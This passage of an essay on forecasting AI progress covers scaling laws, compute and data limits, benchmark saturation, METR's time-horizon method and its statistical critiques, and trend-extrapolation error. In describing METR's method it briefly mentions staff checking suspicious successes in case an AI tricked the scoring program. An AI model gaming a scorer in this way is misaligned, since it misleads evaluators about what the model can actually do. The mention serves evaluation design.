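N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These constants were fitted to models from 2022 and don't describe any current system, but the argument from scale still relies on the form of the formula.

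The team then used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Putting those two numbers into the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the result is

L = 1.69 + 0.04 + 0.09 ≈ 1.81

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so training the second model takes a hundred times as much compute. Its loss is about 6 percent lower, and the avoidable part of the loss, above the floor of 1.69, is half as large. Neither figure shows whether the second model can do a particular task, such as a tax return.

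Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) have since revised the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fit was poor because the published exponents were too heavily rounded and a badly chosen setting had stopped the fitting program early. Its error bars were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, while the original team had probably made fewer than 500.

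With the corrected constants, the same tenfold increase lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89. The drop shrinks by almost a third, from 0.12 to 0.09. The new estimate of E, the floor that no amount of scale can take the loss below, is 1.82, slightly above the old formula's prediction of 1.81 for the larger model. The margin of error on E is 0.03, so that prediction may not actually be below the floor, but the two versions describe much the same experiments and disagree about how much improvement is left.

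Other results are similarly mixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues, to increase model size and data in equal proportion, still holds after the corrections. *Skaling* (2026) tested the formula on several collections of training runs. In one of them, it accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in loss, but its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The paper's improved formula had smaller errors, but they also grew with distance from the fitted range.

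A scaling law can fit its data well and still mislead, as the history behind Chinchilla shows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found a smooth scaling law which implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Developers largely followed this and trained huge models on about 300 billion tokens each. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan's team had worked mostly with very small models and had not adjusted the training schedule to the amount of text. They concluded that with ten times the computing power, model size and text should each grow about 3.2-fold. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had four times the parameters of any model in their fit. Chinchilla used the same computing power as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, was a quarter of the size, and beat it on a large range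 of tasks.

So a scaling law passed a real test of extrapolation, after people had followed an equally smooth but mistaken one for two years. The correction also moved Cotra's forecast later, even though needing less compute to reach a given loss should bring AI closer. Her method fixes the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and under the new law a model of that size needs more data.

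### From loss to abilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that people who expect scaling to lead to AGI misread the scaling laws. The laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, but users care about what a model can do, and no law predicts which new abilities appear at a given level of prediction error. Larger models had gained new abilities so far, but the two saw no regularity that would justify expecting this to continue. They put the chance that scaling alone leads to AGI at virtually zero.

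They are right that the formula contains no term for abilities, and researchers who use scaling laws accept this. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and notes that Hoffmann and colleagues therefore checked their conclusions on such tasks. The model with the lower predicted loss did better in those checks.

An ability can seem to appear suddenly even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the task in 0.5 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it finishes in 8 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent in 61 percent. The completion rate stays near zero for a long time and then jumps, so the steady improvement is easier to see by scoring individual steps.

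Narayanan and Kapoor grant that abilities would be predictable if people found a measure that changes smoothly, but say such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. A forecaster can predict a larger model's loss from its inputs, then use earlier models' results to convert that loss into a test score. The conversion works only where earlier models scored above zero. If no model has even partly done a task, the forecaster has no scores to fit, and until recently this was true of much of the work covered by the definition of advanced AI.

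Since 2024, models have gained abilities that few people would have predicted from a loss curve, such as finding proofs of famous conjectures. This counts against any expectation that new abilities would soon stop appearing. It does not refute the narrower claim about scaling alone, because developers changed what they were scaling during that time.

### Reinforcement training and longer reasoning

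The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put growing effort into two other uses of computing power. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The other comes after training, when a model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

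Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) guessed that GPT-5 was not built on a substantially better pretrained model than its predecessors, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement training than from further pretraining. This is an outsider's inference about one company. But Astral Codex Ten also finds that the length of tasks AI can finish began to grow faster around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Cotra's framework had no variable for this change.

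Longer reasoning raises the cost of every answer, whereas developers pay for training only once. The usual approximation is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token, and running the model takes two. Training Chinchilla therefore took as much computing power as it would take to generate 4.2 trillion tokens with it, or 420 million answers with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each.

This complicates extrapolation. "Ten times more compute" used to mean a bigger model trained on more text, and a published formula gave the expected loss. Now it can mean more practice on problems or more thinking per question, each with different returns that text-prediction loss does not measure. A forecaster who counts only pretraining compute may see a slowdown where developers have simply shifted compute to other uses. One who adds all the compute together is extending a trend line whose later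 points cover a different mix of uses than its earlier ones.

### Limits on data, chips, power and money

Data looks like the nearest limit on pretraining. The Longterm Wiki cites Epoch's estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist and that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. As a rough check, at the ratio used for Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ calculations, 54 times the estimate for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. At the current rate, that much growth takes two and a half years, so the text would run short around the beginning of 2028.

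A shortage of text need not stop scaling. Developers can repeat text (Hoffmann and colleagues already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times in training), use video and sound, or pay people to write. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly point out that data never runs out but costs more and more to get. Reinforcement training also relies more on problems with checkable answers than on prose.

The supply of chips sets a firmer limit. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold. If both rates continued, the share of the world's new chips needed for the largest run would double every year. Starting from a hypothetical 1 percent, it would reach 100 percent in less than seven years, leaving no new chips to serve customers. Long before then, either chip production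 has to grow faster or training compute has to grow more slowly.

Developers have partly avoided this problem by letting training runs last longer, but runs cannot keep getting longer either. A run that takes many years will lose to a competitor's run that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (2025) estimates that even if companies accepted three-year runs, they would reach the limit in about 2031, with an 80 percent range of 2028 to 2039.

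Electricity matters more as a physical bottleneck than as an expense. In the cost study on the Longterm Wiki, energy made up only 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a leading model, against 47 to 67 percent for hardware and 29 to 49 percent for research staff. Developers could pay several times the going rate for power without changing the total much. But they cannot run a data centre without a grid connection, and price trends don't show how fast utilities will build.

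Money may run out first. Anthropic's spending on computing was close to 40 billion dollars a year in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it is growing fourfold annually. After three more years at that rate, this one company would be spending about 2.5 trillion dollars a year, or some 8 percent of current US economic output. Its revenue would have to grow almost as fast, or investors would have to believe that it soon would. The second premise of the argument for advanced AI is that the inputs, or substitutes for them, will keep growing. For growth at the present pace, that premise is therefore sound for a few years but doubtful beyond about 2030.

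But a slowdown would not necessarily delay advanced AI by much. Suppose advanced AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's models, a number chosen only for illustration. At 15-fold growth a year, getting there would take two and a half years. If growth in training compute slows to the 2.5-fold growth of chip sales while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, it would take less than three and a half years. If training compute stops growing but algorithms somehow keep improving at the same rate, it would take a little over six years.

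## Extrapolating measured capabilities

A forecaster can ignore the inputs and extrapolate AI's measured abilities directly, which avoids having to infer those abilities from a model's loss. Developers and outside researchers have tested AI models for years, so there is a record of what AI could do at each date. This method works only if the measure keeps rising with ability, which most test scores don't do.

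### Scores that stop at 100 percent

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models, and most benchmarks give a percentage of correct answers. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set of questions. Twenty-two months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools, a gain of 66 points, or three points a month. Another year at that pace would give a score of 110 percent, which is impossible, so the pace must slow.

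A forecaster can avoid this absurdity by extrapolating the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage, since odds have no upper limit. A score of 8 percent means odds of 0.087 to 1, and 74.2 percent means odds of 2.9 to 1. The odds grew 33-fold, doubling about every four months. Another year of such growth would give odds of 19 to 1, or 95 percent.

That score is at least possible, but it is still a forecast about one set of questions. A model that can barely reach 95 percent and one that could answer much harder questions would get almost the same score. The last few points may also depend more on mistakes in the answer key than on the models. Researchers call a test saturated when scores bunch near the top and the test no longer separates good models from better ones.

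Scores can also bunch near zero. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of small interactive puzzles. People could solve every puzzle, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. Forecasters had no trend to extend that month, because a score near zero doesn't show whether a model is close to solving the puzzles or nowhere near. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard test software, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. ARC Prize also verified a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra with software adapted to OpenAI's models, so changing the software raised that model's score by about 30 points. The test had gone from too hard to nearly too easy in eight months.

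Between a benchmark's floor and ceiling, percentage scores rank models but don't measure how far apart they are in ability. How much a model must improve to go from 60 to 70 percent depends on how much harder the additional questions are than the ones it already answers correctly. A straight-line trend in scores may therefore reflect how the test's makers chose the questions.

### How METR measures a time horizon

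METR grades tasks by how long they take a person, and there is always a longer task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method for METR. It has five steps:

1. Time skilled people on a set of tasks.
2. Have an AI attempt the same tasks several times.
3. Fit a curve that gives the AI's chance of success for each length of task.
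4. Read off the length at which the chance is 50 percent. This is the AI's time horizon.
5. Repeat this for many AIs, plot the logarithm of the horizon against the release date, and fit a straight line.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires have about five years of relevant experience on average and get broadly the same instructions as the AI. METR measures a task's length by the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, give two hours, the square root of their product. Because these people have never seen the project before, a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new hire, and someone who already knew the code might need far less.

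The AI then attempts each task at least six times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR's staff check suspicious successes, in case the AI has tricked the scoring program. The AI is usually several times faster than a person, but its speed doesn't affect the result.

The curve in the third step is a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The computer looks for the values of h and β that best match the AI's results. If t equals h, the fraction is 1 and the chance is 50 percent, so h is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For an imaginary AI with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives these results:

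| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 92% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 60% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 24 hours | 18% |

The chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so an AI with a 50 percent horizon of two hours finishes nearly a fifth of day-long tasks and fails four in ten one-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is 12 minutes, a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. Real AIs show similar gaps. In METR's March 2026 figures, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of just over an hour.

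The 80 percent figure is less trustworthy than it looks. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) warns that the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. When an AI gets better at very hard tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the AI's 80 percent horizon.

The 50 percent figure is an average over tasks of similar length, and the AI's chance of success on any one of them can be far from 50 percent. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours for GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AIs. All of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with the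 roughly 60 percent expected if attempts were independent. The time a task takes humans is therefore a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI, and some other property of the task decides most individual cases.

The fifth step uses the horizons to calculate a growth rate. On METR's original tasks, for example, the first version of GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 138 minutes. That is a 26-fold increase, or 4.7 doublings, in 29 months, which is about one doubling every six months. METR estimates the rate for all the leading models together with a regression. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first four steps don't use release dates. The straight line on the logarithmic plot is therefore an empirical result that METR did not build into the method.

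### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

The doubling time of seven months comes from METR's original study in March 2025. An exponential curve fitted the study's data much better than a straight line, which would add the same number of minutes each year. It also fitted better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date.

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks. It removed 15 of the 170, many of them because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty, and added 73, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 of its 33 models again. The long-run trend stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper:

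| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so both trends start from the same three old measurements. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the two task sets share 155 tasks, so the second set is not an independent replication of the first.

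The other two rows changed because the new tasks lowered the measured horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, though the models themselves were unchanged. GPT-5 went from 138 to 214 minutes, and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty, which it says is a natural result of adding tasks without rigid rules for choosing them.

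The newer figures, 3.6 months and 27 hours, come from METR's November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The 3.6-month doubling time is about 110 days, which falls between the January figures for trends that start in 2023 and in 2024.

The 27-hour horizon from November was measured on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, so it can't be compared with older levels. Comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours from February 2026 would suggest that the horizon grew 2.25-fold in nine months, which would mean a doubling time of almost eight months and a sharp slowdown. But when METR changed a third of its tasks in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55 percent, and nobody can tell from the two figures how much of the apparent slowdown also comes from a change in tasks.

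### Projecting a work month and a work year

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month. Counted from 27 hours, the doublings needed are:

log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6

log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait from November 2026.

| Time horizon | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 to 10 months, around September 2027 | 18 months, around mid-2028 |
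| One work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months, autumn 2028 | 43 months, mid-2030 |

So if either trend continues, AI will complete half of the month-long tasks of this kind within two years. The choice between the two rates moves that date by nine months, and moves the date for tasks that take a work year by almost two years.

An employer would want an assistant that succeeds more than half the time. If the 80 percent horizon is a tenth of the 50 percent horizon, as it roughly was for Claude Opus 4.6, reaching a work month at 80 percent takes another 3.3 doublings. At the fast rate, this adds a year and moves the date to about September 2028. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates, which supports this conversion. Requiring 99 percent would move the date later still, but nobody can say by how much, because METR doesn't have enough very short tasks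 to measure a 99 percent horizon.

The projection also extends beyond the longest tasks on which METR has published a full analysis. None of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set is longer than 30 hours. A work month is more than five times that length, and a work year is 67 times.

Even checking whether the forecast has come true will be hard. METR would need tasks that take a person a month or more, and people to do them. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled labour. Fifty month-long tasks would require 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's work. Fifty year-long tasks would require 200,000 hours, or a century for one person, and the AIs being tested would be long out of date before the work was finished. METR could instead have experts estimate the times, as it already does for most of its long tasks, but then the vertical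 axis of its chart would consist largely of guesses.

### What the checks on the data found

As AIs approached the end of METR's task list, the uncertainty about their horizons became very large. When an AI succeeds at most of the long tasks, there are only a handful of failures from which to estimate its limit. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a central estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is 13 months of progress at the November growth rate. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours on the January tasks were unreliable.

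The curve-fitting makes this worse, because a better record can produce a shorter time horizon. In an analysis for METR in March 2026, Alexander Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Real AIs occasionally fail at trivial tasks. The logistic curve allows for almost no such failures unless it is flatter, and a flatter curve reaches the 50 percent line later. Without those failures, the curve can drop steeply where the AI starts to struggle. Barry also tried about ten other kinds of curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

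A model's place on the chart can also depend on a few tasks. METR keeps all but about 15 percent of its tasks secret. When Barry left out the public ones, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent, to just over seven hours, while most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all of the drop came from five machine learning tasks at which Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and Barry suspects that the result only illustrates how noisy the estimates are, which seems right.

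The human times are another weak point. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and used estimates for the rest. Barry calculates that 80 percent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the estimates within a factor of four. These errors bias the longest times upward, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. Barry's best guess is that correcting for this would shorten the strongest models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

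Another error works in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of successful attempts only. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in four and six hours, and the other two give up after ten. METR's method gives a length of about five hours, although half of the people could not do the task in ten. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. This is about as large as Barry's correction, so the two may roughly offset each other.

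In late November, ErnestScribbler published an analysis that varied the human times in several ways, to allow for small numbers of attempts and for tasks that no person had finished. Its main result is that the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's people were systematically slower or faster than the professionals they represent, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another.

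If METR's human testers took twice as long as they should have, the true length of every task is half METR's estimate, and so is every AI's time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, halving every value moves the whole line down by the same distance without changing its slope. GPT-4's horizon would drop from 5.4 minutes to 2.7 and GPT-5's from 138 to 69, but GPT-5's would still be 26 times as long as GPT-4's.

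An error of this kind therefore shifts the projected date by only a little over four months at the fast rate, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. If the true horizon in November was 62 hours instead of 27, the horizon would reach a work month after five months, and if it was 12 hours, after about 14 months.

Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler describes one that the public data can't rule out. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, who would have finished faster than a typical professional and made the long tasks look shorter than they are. METR would then have underestimated the newest models most, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

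The "less than 10 percent" figure deserves only limited confidence, however, because every version of the analysis used tasks that METR had already chosen. When METR changed about a third of its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by 20 percent. Barry also considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical issue. Forecasts also depend on which curve is used for the trend. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves that are similar over the past data but give very different forecasts.

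### Where an extra hour is cheap

METR fits its logistic curve on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with the January set of 228 tasks and the results of 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve of joined pieces that can bend to fit the data. They also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. They then fitted their models on four fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the AIs' success on the remaining fifth. Their models predicted success more accurately than METR's on all 12 measures they tried.

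The spline is close to a straight line except between about two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. For an AI, a half-hour task in METR's collection is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one. An AI whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. The horizons of GPT-4-era AIs were in this range, and they changed the most in the new analysis.

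Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest recent models. But they point out that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the longest tasks that exist today, which would make the projection wrong. Either change would be consistent with the data up to 30 hours. If month-long tasks are little harder for an AI than week-long ones, perhaps because both consist of the same cycle of trying something, testing it and correcting it, AIs would progress from one to the other very quickly. If long tasks instead require something that short ones don't, such as remembering in the fourth week why a decision was made in the first, the horizon could stall even while AIs kept improving at the same pace.

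### Building one scale from many benchmarks

METR's method needs a human completion time for every task, which limits it to tasks that someone has paid people to do. A capability index doesn't need these times, because it combines many ordinary benchmark results into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

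The method is a form of item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an unknown capability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and an unknown steepness a. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same logistic curve METR uses, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of a task's length. A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores.

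Three imaginary models show how this joins up tests from different years.

| | Old, easy benchmark | New, hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (oldest) | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 95% | 27% |
| Model C (newest) | not tested | 88% |

If every steepness is 1 and Model A's capability is 0, then Model A's score of 50 percent on the old benchmark means that benchmark's difficulty is also 0. Model B's 95 percent on it requires a capability of 3. Model B scores only 27 percent on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark has a difficulty of 4. Model C's 88 percent on the new benchmark requires a capability of 6. Model C is therefore as far ahead of Model B as Model B is ahead of Model A, even though Models A and C have no benchmark in common.

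The index can therefore keep rising after any single benchmark has saturated, as long as harder ones keep appearing and some models are tested on both the old and the new. But an error in one score carries over to the estimates that depend on it. If Model B had been trained on the answers to the old benchmark and its true capability were only 2, then the new benchmark's difficulty would really be 3 and Model C's capability 5. One bad score distorts the estimates less when the table has many benchmarks and models.

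Without human times, the scores are not meaningful by themselves. The zero is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call one model twice as capable as another or to give the index a doubling time. A forecaster can draw a straight line through the scores and predict that the best model will reach 12 in two years, but no one knows what a model with a score of 12 can do. The forecaster can convert the 12 into an expected percentage on each existing benchmark, but once models have outgrown those benchmarks, most of the percentages will be close to 100.

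Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't refer to hours. When they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's points almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected time horizons did. METR may in effect be charting a general ability score, with hours as labels on the axis. If so, the steady rise on the chart is real, and the hour labels are its least reliable part.

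Ho and colleagues use their index to forecast as well as to compare models. Such a forecast is easy to backtest. The forecaster hides the most recent scores, fits the trend to the older ones, extends it, and compares the result with the hidden scores. This is a stricter test than checking how well the trend fits, because a flexible curve can match almost any set of points it was fitted to.

METR estimates that scores on AECI, an index that Anthropic uses for its own models, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If that is right, extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have predicted only about half of the gain. METR thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably explains much of the acceleration, but says it has no decisive evidence.

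The choice of benchmarks in a capability index matters as much as the method for combining them. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are ideal for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without checkable answers. Checkable tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks, so an index built from whatever benchmarks exist will tend to overrepresent them. The index may then rise faster than AI's ability to do other intellectual work.

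## Whether the curve continues, bends or steepens

Time horizons and capability indexes have both risen along fairly straight lines, but infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and they can go anywhere after the last point.

### What makes a pattern fit to project

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented colour word, "grue". Suppose an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. From the same evidence, someone who projects "green" expects an emerald dug up in 2031 to be green, while someone who projects "grue" expects it to be blue.

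Goodman answered the obvious objection, that the definition of "grue" includes a date, by saying that this depends on the language. "Bleen" means blue if examined before 2030, and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, otherwise bleen", and would think that "green" was the word whose definition included a date.

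Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used the words. They have relied on "green" in many predictions and on "grue" in none, so "green" is better entrenched. He called a term fit for prediction "projectible".

A grue-like version of "the time horizon keeps doubling" is "the time horizon keeps doubling until New Year's Eve 2026 and then never changes again". Every measurement so far fits both, but nobody would bet on the sudden stop, because no known process behaves like that. Gradual levelling off, however, is familiar from the S-curves along which epidemics, children and whole technologies have grown. The S-curve is therefore about as well entrenched as the exponential, so Goodman's test can rule out curves with arbitrary breaks but can't be used to choose between these two.

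Skeptics also rightly complain that anyone who looks long enough can find a straight line. A forecaster with ten measures of AI progress, five possible starting years and three kinds of scale can draw 150 graphs. If one graph in 50 looks straight by luck, the forecaster can show those three and leave out the other 147.

Forecasters can avoid picking a measure and scale that suit their conclusion by choosing both before the results come in. METR published its chart in March 2025, and the leading models released since then have fallen on or above its trend line. The slope has been less reliable. METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time is less than half as long if the line starts in 2024 instead of 2019, so a forecaster who picks the starting year after seeing the data can largely determine the result.

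### How uncertainty grows with distance

Even when everyone agrees on the kind of curve, a forecast gets worse the further ahead it goes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much worse. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average change per year, and n(t) is a random change in year t, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Each random change shifts the series permanently, so the forecaster starts from the latest value and adds μ for each year ahead.

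If the forecaster has m past yearly changes to learn from and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ comes from future shocks, because τ independent shocks, each with a variance of σ², add up to a variance of σ²τ. The τ²/m comes from not knowing the true drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m noisy changes, which gives the estimate a variance of σ²/m. The same error is repeated in each of the τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ².

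The table uses an invented quantity that grew by an average of two doublings a year over five years, with a standard deviation of half a doubling from year to year. It gives the typical error, meaning one standard deviation.

| Years ahead | Expected growth | Typical error | As a factor | As time on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 doublings | 0.5 doublings | 1.5 | 3 months |
| 5 | 10 doublings | 1.6 doublings | 3 | 9 months |
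| 10 | 20 doublings | 2.7 doublings | 7 | 16 months |
| 20 | 40 doublings | 5 doublings | 32 | 2½ years |

With five years of records, most of the error in forecasts up to five years ahead comes from chance variation in future years. Beyond that, the forecast covers a longer period than the records do, and most of the error comes from the poorly estimated slope. With 20 years of records, the typical error in a 20-year forecast would be a factor of 9 instead of 32.

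To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Then, starting from each past year, they used only the previous six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all.

The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The simple formula doesn't account for the tendency of good years to follow good years. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. They found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years, though over longer periods costs fell a little more slowly than predicted. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless.

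This is some of the best evidence that extrapolating technology trends works, but the test was easier than real forecasting. It excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone forecasting the price of nuclear electricity in its early days could not have known to exclude it.

They also found that the technologies that improved fastest were the most erratic. A seven-month doubling time is shorter than any in their data, including that of DNA sequencing. If their fitted relation between speed and volatility holds for AI time horizons, and squared errors are again twice what the simple formula predicts, then a five-year forecast based on seven years of data will typically be off by about three years' growth. That is probably too pessimistic, since METR's points have stayed closer to their trend line than the relation implies, but a forecast five years ahead still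 can't justify naming a particular month.

### A plateau predicted for 2026

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data did not support exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had been the best of their time, the latest from November 2025. METR had also tried this and put the inflection point, where an S-curve stops getting steeper, far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

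Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so it typically missed by about five minutes and METR's by about 18. But they fitted it to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so that missing by a factor of two counts equally at any length. The early models hardly matter when errors are counted in minutes. Overestimating GPT-4's horizon by a factor of two would be an error of about five minutes, while getting GPT-5's wrong by a tenth would be an error of 14. The S-curve therefore mostly described the last few models. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fair.

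They also built a model that would explain the plateau. It treats a time horizon as the product of the base model's abilities and the abilities added by training it to reason, each following its own S-curve. They proved that several staggered S-curves multiplied together can look like one long exponential until the last of them levels off. In their fit, base abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning abilities would pass theirs in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then flattens unless there is a new breakthrough.

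A simple S-curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point with a horizon of 138 minutes, so the ceiling could not have been much above four and a half hours. METR's revised tasks of January 2026 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, which would lift the ceiling to about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of 12 hours on those tasks, but its margin of error reached down to 5.3 hours, so that result alone didn't rule out the ceiling. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks, nearly four times the ceiling. The change of tasks is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

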